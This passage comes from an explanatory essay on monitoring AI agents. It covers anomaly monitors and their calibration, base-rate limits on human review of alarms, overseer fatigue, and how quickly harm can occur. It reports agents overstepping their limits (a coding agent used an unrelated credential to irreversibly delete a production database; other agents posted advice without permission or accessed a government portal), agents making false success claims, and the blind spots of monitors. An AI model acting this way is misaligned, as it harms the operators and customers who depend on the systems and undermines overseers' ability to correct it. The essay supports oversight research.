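The alarm goes off when *W*ₜ reaches a threshold θ. Subtracting *k* makes the total drift downwards during ordinary work. Without the maximum with zero, a long stretch of ordinary work would push the total far below zero and hide later trouble.

At one of the settings that Kumar and colleagues tested, the threshold θ is 16.97. In an example with invented scores, a single strange step with *S*ₜ = 6 raises the total from zero to 5.5, and eleven average steps bring it back to zero. If the agent gets stuck and every step scores 2.5, the total grows by 2 per step and passes the threshold on the ninth step. CUSUM is therefore good at detecting trouble that persists, even when no single step is alarming.

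Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using only successful runs, with one part for fitting the signals and another for calibration. They start with a very high threshold, which causes hardly any false alarms, and lower it in steps. At each step they test whether they can reject the hypothesis that the true false-alarm rate is above a chosen limit, such as 10%. They stop when they can't reject it and keep the previous threshold.

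With 100 calibration runs and a 10% budget, for example, a threshold that causes four false alarms passes the test, because a monitor with a true rate of 10% would cause four or fewer only about 2% of the time. A threshold that causes five fails, because the probability of five or fewer is nearly 6% and the test allows 5%. This margin explains why the false-alarm rate usually ends up below the budget.

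### What the alarms caught

The results for the three budgets were as follows.

| False-alarm budget | Realised false-alarm rate | Recall | Median steps from alarm to end of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

At the 10% budget, CURA flagged 30 of the 71 failed runs and missed the other 41. It also flagged 19 of the 290 successful runs, so most of its alarms were right, but precision would be lower in deployments where failures are rarer. The median of 31 steps is measured back from the end of the run, and an agent can do harm long before then.

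These figures were calculated using the same successful runs that were used to set the threshold. Kumar and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure 200 times and measured false alarms on held-out successful runs. At the 10% budget, the false-alarm rate averaged 5.6% and recall averaged 41%, so the result barely changed. It still comes from 71 failures of one agent on one benchmark.

Much of the signal comes from run length, because failed runs tend to be longer. The median successful run took 10 steps and the median failed run took 23. Kumar and colleagues compare monitors on finished runs using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would score 0.5. CURA's full set of signals scores 0.828. Counting output tokens alone scores 0.802, and the difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.101).

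CURA compares more favourably during a run. At the 10% budget it detects 30 failures, compared with 24 for a CUSUM on tokens alone and 24 for an alarm that goes off at step 40. At the 20% budget it detects 43, compared with 33 for the step limit and 27 for the token alarm. At the 5% budget it detects only one more failure than the token alarm, so an organisation that can tolerate few false alarms would gain little from CURA's added complexity, at least with this agent.

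To test whether the alarms were useful, Kumar and colleagues also reran 70 of the failed tasks, keeping one for a separate case study, using the alarm threshold for the 20% budget. When the alarm went off, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, inspected the task, the plan, the recent steps and the current screen. It could then send the executor a short correction or force it to make a new plan, at most twice. The alarm went off in 38 of the 70 runs, and 23 failures became successes.

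Rerunning the failed tasks with Claude Opus 5 as the planner from the start also rescued 23, so the alarms achieved the same number with the stronger model involved in about half the runs. But the two methods intervened in different ways, and no group brought in the stronger model at random moments. Kumar and colleagues add that ordinary variation between reruns could explain 13 of the changed outcomes in each group, so the alarm itself may account for far fewer than 23 rescues. Of the 46 successful tasks that the monitor wrongly flagged, 8 failed when the agent repeated them with the stronger model on call. The net gain was 15 tasks, from 290 solved to 305.

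### Quick failures and wrong plans

CURA's recall varied greatly by type of task. It caught 17 of 28 failures in tasks that involved several applications, where the agent tended to struggle for a long time. It caught 2 of 9 in the browser and none of the 5 in the media player and the word processor. The numbers for individual programs are very small, but the missed runs share a pattern in which the agent works briefly, repeats little, and ends with a confident false claim.

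*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, a 2026 benchmark, contains a clear example of such a failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro has to return an item to Amazon. It submits the request, and the test environment sends back a forged success message. The agent declares the job finished at step five without checking the order's status. A five-step run would need an average risk score of about 3.9 per step to set off CURA's alarm at the 10% budget, and nothing in this run looks unusual enough for that.

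Short failures are common elsewhere too. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built another CUSUM monitor that learns only from healthy runs and tested it on agent runs from a different project. In 61% of the failed runs, no more than three steps remained after the error began. The monitor ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well (AUROC 0.745), but it detected only 4.8% of the failures when false alarms were limited to 5%.

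The monitor can miss a wrong plan even in a long run. In one OSWorld document-editing task, the agent made false assumptions about the required style, planned deletions on that basis and carried them out correctly, which would have earned a score of 0.29. When Kumar and colleagues gave the same executor the right content, it scored 0.99. They found no irregularity in its behaviour that distinguished the two runs. The agent acted on a false belief, as in the theoretical examples, and CURA had no reference, such as a style guide, to check the plan against.

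Dubey found a similar pattern on a benchmark that sorts unsafe runs by type. The monitor detected 51% of the runs in which agents exceeded their privileges but only 4% of those in which they gave inaccurate information. An agent can produce a false statement as fluently and quickly as a true one, so the error may not change the behaviour that the monitor measures.

Monitors of this kind also depend on the agent they were calibrated for. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the planner with the stronger model and kept the monitor unchanged, the monitor's false-alarm rate tripled. Dubey calibrated a monitor on one small open model and applied it to another with the same tasks and tools. The monitor did no better than chance and raised an alarm in 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on the second model, its AUROC rose to 0.885.

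Recalibration requires a supply of runs that are known to be successful. OSWorld has evaluation scripts that check the result of each task, but many real deployments have nothing similar. The agent's own claims can't replace these checks, since one in five success claims in the OSWorld experiment was false. An organisation that calibrated on claimed successes would train the monitor to treat some failures as normal.

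### A guarantee about false alarms only

Kumar and colleagues call CURA's alarms "certified", by which they mean that, with 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate stays within the budget on runs like the successful ones used for calibration. This doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect any failures, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would also meet the requirement.

A monitor's false-alarm budget doesn't show whether the monitor can detect failures. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tests a monitor that estimates the risk of failure from the steps an agent has taken so far. The study trained 48 versions, which differed in benchmark, settings and random seed, and gave each a false-alarm budget of 10%. Of these, 25 raised no alarm in any test run, including all 12 versions for WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. So many successful runs had reached the highest risk level that no usable threshold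 stayed within the budget. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, the monitor reached a recall of 84% with a false-alarm rate of 9%. On TerminalBench, which consists of command-line tasks, recall was never above 31%.

All these results concern accidental errors, and they give no assurance about an agent that adapts its behaviour to its monitor.

### Checks with a reference

Language models did not reliably cover the blind spots in Advani's tests, even though they can read what the agent wrote and judge whether it makes sense. Advani tested five models as judges of customer-service runs, with five kinds of prompt, including one that told the judge to go through the run turn by turn and one that removed everything the agent had said. A further test also gave the judge the full specification of the task. No combination reached an AUROC above 0.65. Judges tended to accept confident closing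 language as evidence of completion, and such language is common in runs with false success.

Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did better than the model judges, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks that weren't in their training data. However, they need labelled examples from the same field of work. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have overtaken, so the experiment is better evidence of a particular weakness in model judges than of how well the best current judge would do.

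A judge can still complement a behavioural monitor. In one comparison by Dubey, a judge built on Gemini 2.5 Flash caught every run in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which a tool had returned corrupted content. The behavioural monitor caught all the runs with corrupted content. But in other deployments the same monitor missed most failures involving a wrong document, so its success with corrupted content depended on how the corruption showed up in the record.

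Dubey got much better results from simple checks that compare the agent's answer with something definite. One check recalculates the agent's reported total from the figures its tools returned. Another confirms that the agent made every required tool call. Together they caught 96% of the failures and raised no false alarms in 63 sound runs, while the behavioural monitor caught 54% of the same failures with a false-alarm rate of 17%. The study is a single-author preprint that uses mostly small models and many artificially induced failures. But the result fits the theory, because the returned figures serve as a reference, and an answer either satisfies or violates the rule that its total must match them.

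The checks can miss errors in the data they rely on. If a tool returns a wrong but plausible price, recalculating the agent's total from that price will give the same wrong total. A monitor would need a second source for the price to catch the error. Similarly, a check that trusted the forged Amazon message would pass the run, so the monitor would need to look up the order.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, a 2026 study of long runs, supports placing such checks between steps as well as at the end. In the runs it examined, the first error tended to come early, and the agent's accuracy never recovered. The later steps didn't look anomalous on their own, and a monitor that waited for the final result would have detected the failure only after it had happened. The study recommends a check at every step where a reliable answer or a cheap test of consistency is available, though many steps have neither.

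A monitor may correctly flag a mistake that isn't the one that made the run fail. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models to mark the first mistake in failed programming runs. They then restarted the agents from different steps and estimated the chance of success from each. At 66% of the marked steps, that chance didn't drop. Only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. A marked step may contain a real mistake that the agent could still have repaired, or it may come after the run was already lost.

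## What a person can do with an alarm

When a monitor flags a run, someone has to decide whether the alarm is right. The argument's second premise is that a person can do this. The difficulty depends partly on the person, but also on how many false alarms there are for each real one.

### Mostly false alarms

Write *F* for "the run fails" and *A* for "the monitor raises an alarm". The probability that both happen is P(*A* | *F*) × P(*F*), and it is also P(*F* | *A*) × P(*A*). Setting the two equal gives Bayes' rule:

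P(*F* | *A*) = P(*A* | *F*) × P(*F*) / P(*A*).

The left side is precision, and P(*A* | *F*) is recall. Dividing by the same expression for sound runs removes P(*A*) and leaves a simpler form:

odds of failure after an alarm = odds of failure before it × (recall / false-alarm rate).

At its 10% budget, the CURA monitor had a recall of 0.423 and a false-alarm rate of 0.066, so an alarm multiplies the odds of failure by about 6.4. But if only 1% of runs fail, the odds start at 1 to 99, and an alarm raises them to about 1 to 15.

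If 1% of 10,000 runs fail, CURA would flag about 42 of the 100 failures. It would also flag about 653 of the 9,900 successful runs, so its precision would be 6%. If reviewing an alarm takes five minutes, reviewing them all would take about 58 hours, or about 80 minutes for each real failure found. If only 0.1% of runs fail, there would be about 4 true alarms and 659 false ones, for a precision of about 0.6%. A person reviewing alarms for eight hours a day would then find a real failure about every day and a half.

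A different threshold changes the size of the queue but doesn't solve the problem. If 1% of 10,000 runs failed, CURA's three settings would give the following results.

| False-alarm budget | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Hours of review | Failures with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28 | 238 | 10.6% | 22 | 72 |
| 10% | 42 | 653 | 6.1% | 58 | 58 |
| 20% | 61 | 1,574 | 3.7% | 136 | 39 |

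The absence of an alarm isn't very informative either. At the 10% budget, about 0.6% of the runs without an alarm would fail, compared with 1% of all runs.

These calculations assume that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same when moving from the OSWorld benchmark, where about a fifth of the runs failed, to a deployment where failures are rare, but both may change. As an agent improves, it may first stop getting stuck in long struggles, which CURA detects well, and still make the short, confident mistakes that CURA misses. Recall would then be lower than 42%. The false-alarm rate can change too, as it did when Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planner. A monitor calibrated for a particular deployment could do better than CURA did on OSWorld. But for half of the alarms to be real at a 1% failure rate and the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 6.6%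 to about 0.4%.

The argument comes from a computer security paper, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), named after the common mistake of judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. In his example, a computer system records a million events a day, and about 20 of them belong to attacks. Even if a detector catches all 20, it can raise only about one false alarm per 100,000 events if two-thirds of its alarms are to be real. Agent failures are much more common than these attacks, so detecting them involves a milder version of the same problem.

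### Attention, trust and skill

People who supervise automatic equipment have several well-documented difficulties. One is the loss of *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Paying attention to a monotonous display takes effort, and people who seldom see a signal come to expect none. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948) describes an experiment in which people watched a clock hand for two hours and had to report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed a larger share of these jumps after the first half hour than during it.

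People get bored watching for rare errors, which is a good reason to have software monitor the agent. But when fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, a person reviewing the alarms is still watching for rare errors.

People show automation bias when they rely on a system's advice instead of looking for evidence themselves. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested this with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and others had only the instruments. The participants with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they sometimes followed its advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

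An agent's overseer could rely too much on the monitor or dismiss its alarms. Overreliance seems more likely when the monitor is usually right, while people probably learn to dismiss alarms that are wrong fifteen times out of sixteen. Improving precision makes dismissal less likely but overreliance more likely, so it is still necessary to check whether reviewers look at the evidence.

*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is going on and understanding it well enough to act. People build it by doing the work and lose it when they only receive the results. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people do a navigation task with an expert system and then made the system fail. Participants had lower situation awareness under automation, and those with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure.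 Someone who gets an alarm at step 30 of an agent's run is in a similar position, because they have to work out what the agent was trying to do before they can judge whether it went wrong.

The last difficulty is the loss of skill, which Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial control rooms. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Taking over demands the most skill, but the operator no longer gets to practice because the routine work is automated.

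Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured something like this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They compared examinations that doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced an AI aid for finding polyps. The share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study didn't assign doctors at random, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

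### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply these ideas to agents and reach a stronger conclusion, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that the more someone relies on an agent, the less able that person becomes to judge its work. They also think current products make this worse, because developers design them around the agent's output and pay little attention to what the overseer needs.

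It is a position paper, so its evidence comes from other people's research. It cites studies that link sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance, and early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. It also cites developers who describe supervising coding agents as stultifying, and reports of "approval fatigue", in which users stop reading the permission requests they approve. Anthropic has described this problem with its own coding agent.

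Much of this evidence concerns people who use AI for their own work, such as essays or code. It is reasonable to infer that overseeing agents has the same effect, since an overseer also does less of the underlying task, but testing this would require measuring how well the same people judge agents' work before and after months of oversight.

The paper's most worrying and most speculative claim is that training systems on people's approvals could make later approvals even less reliable. Developers often use these approvals to train or evaluate their systems, but a tired overseer tends to approve a plan because it reads well. Training on such approvals could therefore favour confident summaries and simplified plans that discourage scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues call this a *potential* feedback loop and present no data showing that it has occurred. It could arise without any developer intending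 it, if developers optimise for approval when approval no longer tracks whether the work was correct.

The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, whereas an agent acts while the user is still trying to follow its plan. It adds that agents' capabilities are changing faster than people can adjust. The difference between the two tools is real, but the paper leaves open the empirical question of how quickly people can learn to supervise agents.

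### How developers oversee agents

Software developers have more experience with agents than almost anyone else. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom used agents daily, for about an hour each in July and August 2025. The interviews covered what the developers did before, during and after a run, and the researchers grouped the answers into four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing the result.

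Most participants never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and the others skimmed it. When they suspected trouble, it was often because a run had gone on unusually long or taken many turns, which is also much of what CURA detects. One participant would stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again, because correcting it in the middle of a run didn't get it back on track.

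Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers probably didn't watch the agent because they split their work into small pieces that it finished quickly, and then checked the result. The interviews therefore don't show what the same people would do with an agent that works for hours.

Developers also had trouble reviewing the agent's work after the run. They understood its code less well than code they had written themselves. One spent a long time working out where to change something as minor as a font size. Whenever an agent fixed a mistake, it might also have changed something else, so the developers felt they had to review everything again.

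To cope, they used four rules of thumb:

- if the agent's plan is good, its work probably followed the plan;
- if the tests pass, the code is correct;
- a quick look at the output or the agent's explanation will reveal any problem;
- in unfamiliar territory, it is reasonable to trust the agent.

All four rules save time, and Dhanorkar and colleagues regard them as necessary adaptations, not laziness. But each can fail when an alarm is real. An agent can depart from a good plan, and tests can pass while the code skips a required step. The last rule is the most troubling because reviewers check less carefully where they are least able to notice an error. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they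 agreed, although both can make the same mistake.

One developer, who worked on part of a larger system, took no shortcuts and read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on the developer's understanding of the code to make decisions. Others let agents run freely on prototypes and demonstrations. This suggests that people adjust their scrutiny to the stakes, at least when they know them.

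Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all 17 were heavy users, so the interviews can't show how common any habit is. Passi co-wrote the position paper, which cites the interviews repeatedly, so they aren't independent support for it. He also co-wrote the Data & Society primer on the biology laboratory.

A broader survey suggests that frequent human involvement is normal. Wang and colleagues report that *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined 86 deployed systems in 26 fields. In 68% of them the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. A reviewer can still manage ten steps. If organisations extend that limit because agents have improved, reviewers will have more to read for each decision and will have been less involved in the work.

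### Finding errors with a better display

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers do better when they can see the evidence more clearly. It reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser and shows the user its plan, actions and screenshots.

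In the first study, people gave the agent several tasks at once and could intervene at any time. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause was that the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. This happened six times. Only three of the users noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Another user watched the agent collect prices from an unofficial website, recognised that this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway.

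The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An overview of the steps can reassure people even when one of the steps contains a mistake.

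For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full record. Users could click a requirement to see the relevant text and screenshots, with the important parts highlighted. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
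| Mean time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Mean time when the user recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Mean confidence when the user accepted a wrong answer (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy was from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers that they had rejected with the ordinary display.

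The display made people more confident when they were wrong, probably because it put a green tick next to every requirement that the agent's own record listed as met, even when the record was false. The researchers made the annotations by hand but deliberately followed the agent's account, since an automatic version would probably have to rely on it too. The study had only 12 participants, so the results are very uncertain. The effect on confidence could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to very large, and accuracy could plausibly have fallen.

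Wang and colleagues describe a similar result from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed defects with no visible symptoms, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed each fault.

The third study also gives some idea of what a short review can achieve. Its participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer and could use the web freely, but they still missed 11 of 24 errors with each display. If reviewers of CURA's alarms recognised real failures at the same rate, they would confirm about 23 of the 42 flagged failures in the earlier calculation, out of 100 failures in 10,000 runs. Someone would still have to correct them. The comparison is rough, because an alarm that points to the suspicious step could help a reviewer. Reviewers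 could also do worse than the participants, since half of the answers in the study were wrong, and someone who has just dismissed fifteen false alarms may look less carefully at the next one.

### How much review a target requires

A different approach starts with the reliability an organisation needs and works out how much human review it takes to reach it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for this and tests it on 16 agent systems with 750 cases from a clinical-audit benchmark. In each case an agent reads a patient's record, answers a question, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and reports how confident it is. If its confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a clinician. Otherwise the system accepts the answer.

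Let *v* be the share of cases that go to review, *a* the success rate among the answers accepted without review, and *h* the success rate among the reviewed cases. The reliability of the agent and reviewers together is

*R* = (1 − *v*)*a* + *vh*.

The method finds the threshold that reaches the target on one set of cases using the fewest resources, then tests it unchanged on another set. The system qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval is at or above the target, which reduces the chance of it qualifying by luck.

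Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, GPT-5.4 at 72.8% and Sonnet 5 at 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, however, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 audits. Chatrath and colleagues explain that systems with similar accuracy can differ in how well their signals identify the cases that need a person. Average accuracy therefore doesn't show how much review work an agent saves by being unsure about the right cases.

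A 76% target allows almost a quarter of the audits to end with a wrong result, and reaching it still took a clinician's time in three or four out of ten cases.

Overall reliability also depends on *h*, the success rate of the reviewers. The clinical example replays saved runs, so it assumes a value for *h*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of cases go to review and 80% of the answers accepted without review are right. With *h* at 95%, overall reliability is 84.5%. With *h* at 60%, it is 74%, which misses the target. Chatrath and colleagues warn that *h* may fall when a policy sends only the hardest cases to people. Their method can therefore report the lowest value of *h* at which a system still qualifies, and an organisation can test whether its reviewers reach it.

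### What could help

Some evidence supports selective escalation, as in the clinical example. It works best when the signal ranks cases well and a doubtful result can be held until a person reviews it. A monitor-only design can't hold the result, because the action has already taken effect.

A second automatic check could reduce the number of false alarms that people have to review. Suppose another program examines each of CURA's roughly 700 alarms, confirms 90% of the real ones and wrongly confirms 10% of the others. People would then receive about 38 true alarms and 65 false ones. Precision would rise from 6% to 37%, and the review would take less than 9 hours instead of 58. Both rates are invented, and the example assumes that the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. The second check also can't catch the 58 failures that CURA never flagged.

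Another option is to ask reviewers to think before they see a recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own judgement first, or answer a question such as which assumption their approval rests on. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such interventions reduced overreliance on AI advice, although users tended to dislike the designs that worked best. Their experiment tested single decisions, so it doesn't show whether people would keep up the effort through hundreds of alarms.

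Changing the reviewer's job may matter as much as changing the display. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and reviewers who don't benefit from approving the agent's work. They argue that better explanations alone can't fix fatigue or a lack of expertise, which fits the modest results with new displays. They base these proposals on research into other kinds of work and don't test them on people who oversee agents.

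Their most useful proposal may be the *canary*, a known error that an organisation plants in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches it. If reviewers miss too many canaries, the organisation can give them a break or further training, or reduce the number of alarms each person handles. The second premise depends on the share of real errors that a person judges correctly, and canaries measure this share under the person's actual workload. But tracking reviewers this closely is a form of workplace surveillance, and people may learn to spot the planted errors while still missing the real ones.

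## Whether the alarm comes before the harm

Even a reviewer who judges every alarm correctly needs time to do it, and the agent may keep working in the meantime. The argument's third premise is that there is enough time. Whether that holds depends on how fast the monitor and the reviewer respond, and on how soon the agent does something irreversible, meaning something its operators can't undo without unacceptable expense or effort.

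### The timing condition

Let *d* be the time a monitor takes to detect an error after its first visible sign, *j* the time a person takes to notice and judge the alarm, and *s* the time it takes to stop the agent. Let *w* be the time from the first visible sign to the first irreversible effect. The response prevents that effect only if

*d* + *j* + *s* < *w*.

Suppose the monitor takes five seconds to raise an alarm, a person opens it ten minutes later and takes five minutes to judge it, and stopping the agent takes another five seconds. An agent that takes a step every five seconds would take 182 more steps in those 15 minutes and 10 seconds.

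An organisation can remove *j* from the sum by having the monitor pause the agent at every alarm. The person can then take as long as they need, and the condition becomes *d* + *s* < *w*. But every false alarm then interrupts a sound run, and where failures are rare, most alarms from a monitor like CURA would be false. Pausing also doesn't help if the first visible sign is the irreversible effect itself, because *w* is then zero and no monitor can be fast enough.

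Published lead times can make the window look longer than it is, because they often count to the end of the run, as CURA's median lead of 31 steps does. Suppose a failed run lasts 60 steps and the alarm goes off at step 29, which gives a lead of 31 steps. If the agent sent a confidential file to the wrong person at step 20, the alarm came nine steps too late. In general,

useful lead = lead before the end of the run − steps from the irreversible effect to the end.

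In the Alex Turner run, an alarm halfway through the 81 turns of waiting would have come about 40 turns before the waiting ended, but after the unauthorised renaming.

The median also excludes the failures that CURA never flagged, which were more than half of all failures at that setting. Even a lead of many steps may give a person little time. At five seconds per step, 31 steps take about two and a half minutes, so a person who needs five minutes to judge an alarm would finish after the run had ended.

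The measure can also be wrong in the other direction. If an agent writes a faulty report that nobody will read until next week, people have days to correct it after the run ends.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, which its customers' businesses depended on. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

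By Crane's account, the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's *staging environment*, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that its credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at the cloud provider Railway. To do so, it looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single request. Crane reported that the production database and the backups on that volume were gone in nine seconds.

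The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, the date given in the AI Incident Database's entry on PocketOS. Crane wrote in his post that it happened "yesterday afternoon", and he published the post on Saturday 25 April, according to *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). He also calls 23 April "the day before our incident".

Railway confirmed the central facts on its blog. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The token gave access to everything in the account, and Railway's programming interface (API) made such deletions immediately and irreversibly. Crane is the only source for the nine seconds and the details of the agent's task.

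After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. In what he calls its confession, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. The explanation is plausible, but the agent wrote it afterwards, in answer to an accusing question, so it isn't a record of how the agent chose the action. If it is accurate, the agent was acting on a false belief, and its steps before the deletion may have looked like ordinary repair work.

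A monitor that reads completed actions could not have prevented this loss by detecting the deletion, because it would have received the request only after Railway had executed it, when halting the agent could no longer stop the deletion. Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion took less than ten seconds.

There was one earlier sign, the agent's search for a token in files unrelated to its task. A monitor could in principle have raised an alarm when the agent read the file containing the token. But to prevent the deletion, it would have had to stop the agent before the next request, which leaves no time for a person to judge the alarm. It would also have had to treat reading a file containing a credential as grounds for stopping, although programming agents often have legitimate reasons to open such files. The decision would have been much easier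 if a check had held the deletion request itself.

Railway recovered the deleted data, according to a 27 April post by Crane reproduced in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Abdelwahab says that the customer got all its data back and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface.

Railway could therefore reverse the deletion, but PocketOS couldn't that weekend, because the newest backup it could restore by itself was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Recovering the database on Monday didn't undo that disruption.

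The short window came from Railway's API, and a person could make the same mistake. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a post on Railway's support forum, a customer reports deleting the wrong volume with the same API call on 13 April, also while trying to fix a configuration problem. That volume also held production data.

Railway has since announced that customers can undo volume deletions through the API for 48 hours, as they already could on its website (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). This lengthens the window *w* from practically zero to two days without any improvement in detection. Two days can still be too short for an office that closes at weekends. If the same deletion happened on a Friday afternoon now, the window would end on Sunday afternoon, before anyone opened the alarm on Monday.

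### Two hours at Meta, twelve weeks in Australia

In other incidents, the delay was in noticing the problem. Srikumar and Nguyen attribute the two-hour exposure of data at Meta in March 2026 to an internal agent, but more detailed reports say a person caused it by following the agent's advice. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an employee used an agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted an answer without permission. When an engineer acted on the answer, large amounts of data became accessible to engineers who weren't authorised to see it. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, also reports that the exposure lasted about two hours, and that Meta confirmed the agent gave faulty guidance.

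A monitor that tracked only the agent's actions would have recorded the agent posting an answer. The engineer made the change that exposed the data, so detecting that change would also have required monitoring data access.

This kind of harm grows with time, unlike a deletion. If a monitor had raised an alarm and someone had closed the access after ten minutes, the exposure would have been about 92% shorter, though an unauthorised employee might still have opened a file in the first minute. A monitor that fails the timing condition can therefore still limit the harm, even though it can't prevent it altogether. If harm accumulates at a steady rate *h*, the total is *h* × (*d* + *j* + *s*), plus whatever accumulated before the first visible sign, so every minute saved reduces the harm.

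The other case took much longer to come to light. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Australia's public health insurance. The dates come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal | 0 |
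| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

Australia's prime minister gave the date of the access as 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The access happened between about four and five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so time zones may explain the difference.

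OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, which could reveal the access but not prevent it. Faster detection would have solved only part of the problem. Services Australia's security team first read about the incident 84 days after it happened. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI documented it, and at least 29 more passed before an email about it reached the team's inbox. The email then went unread for about a day and a half because the team checked that inbox once a day.

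The data left the portal that first morning, so even an alarm on the same day could have come too late to stop it. An early alarm would still have helped, because Services Australia could have fixed the vulnerability almost three months sooner. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information.

### Five seconds in Tempe

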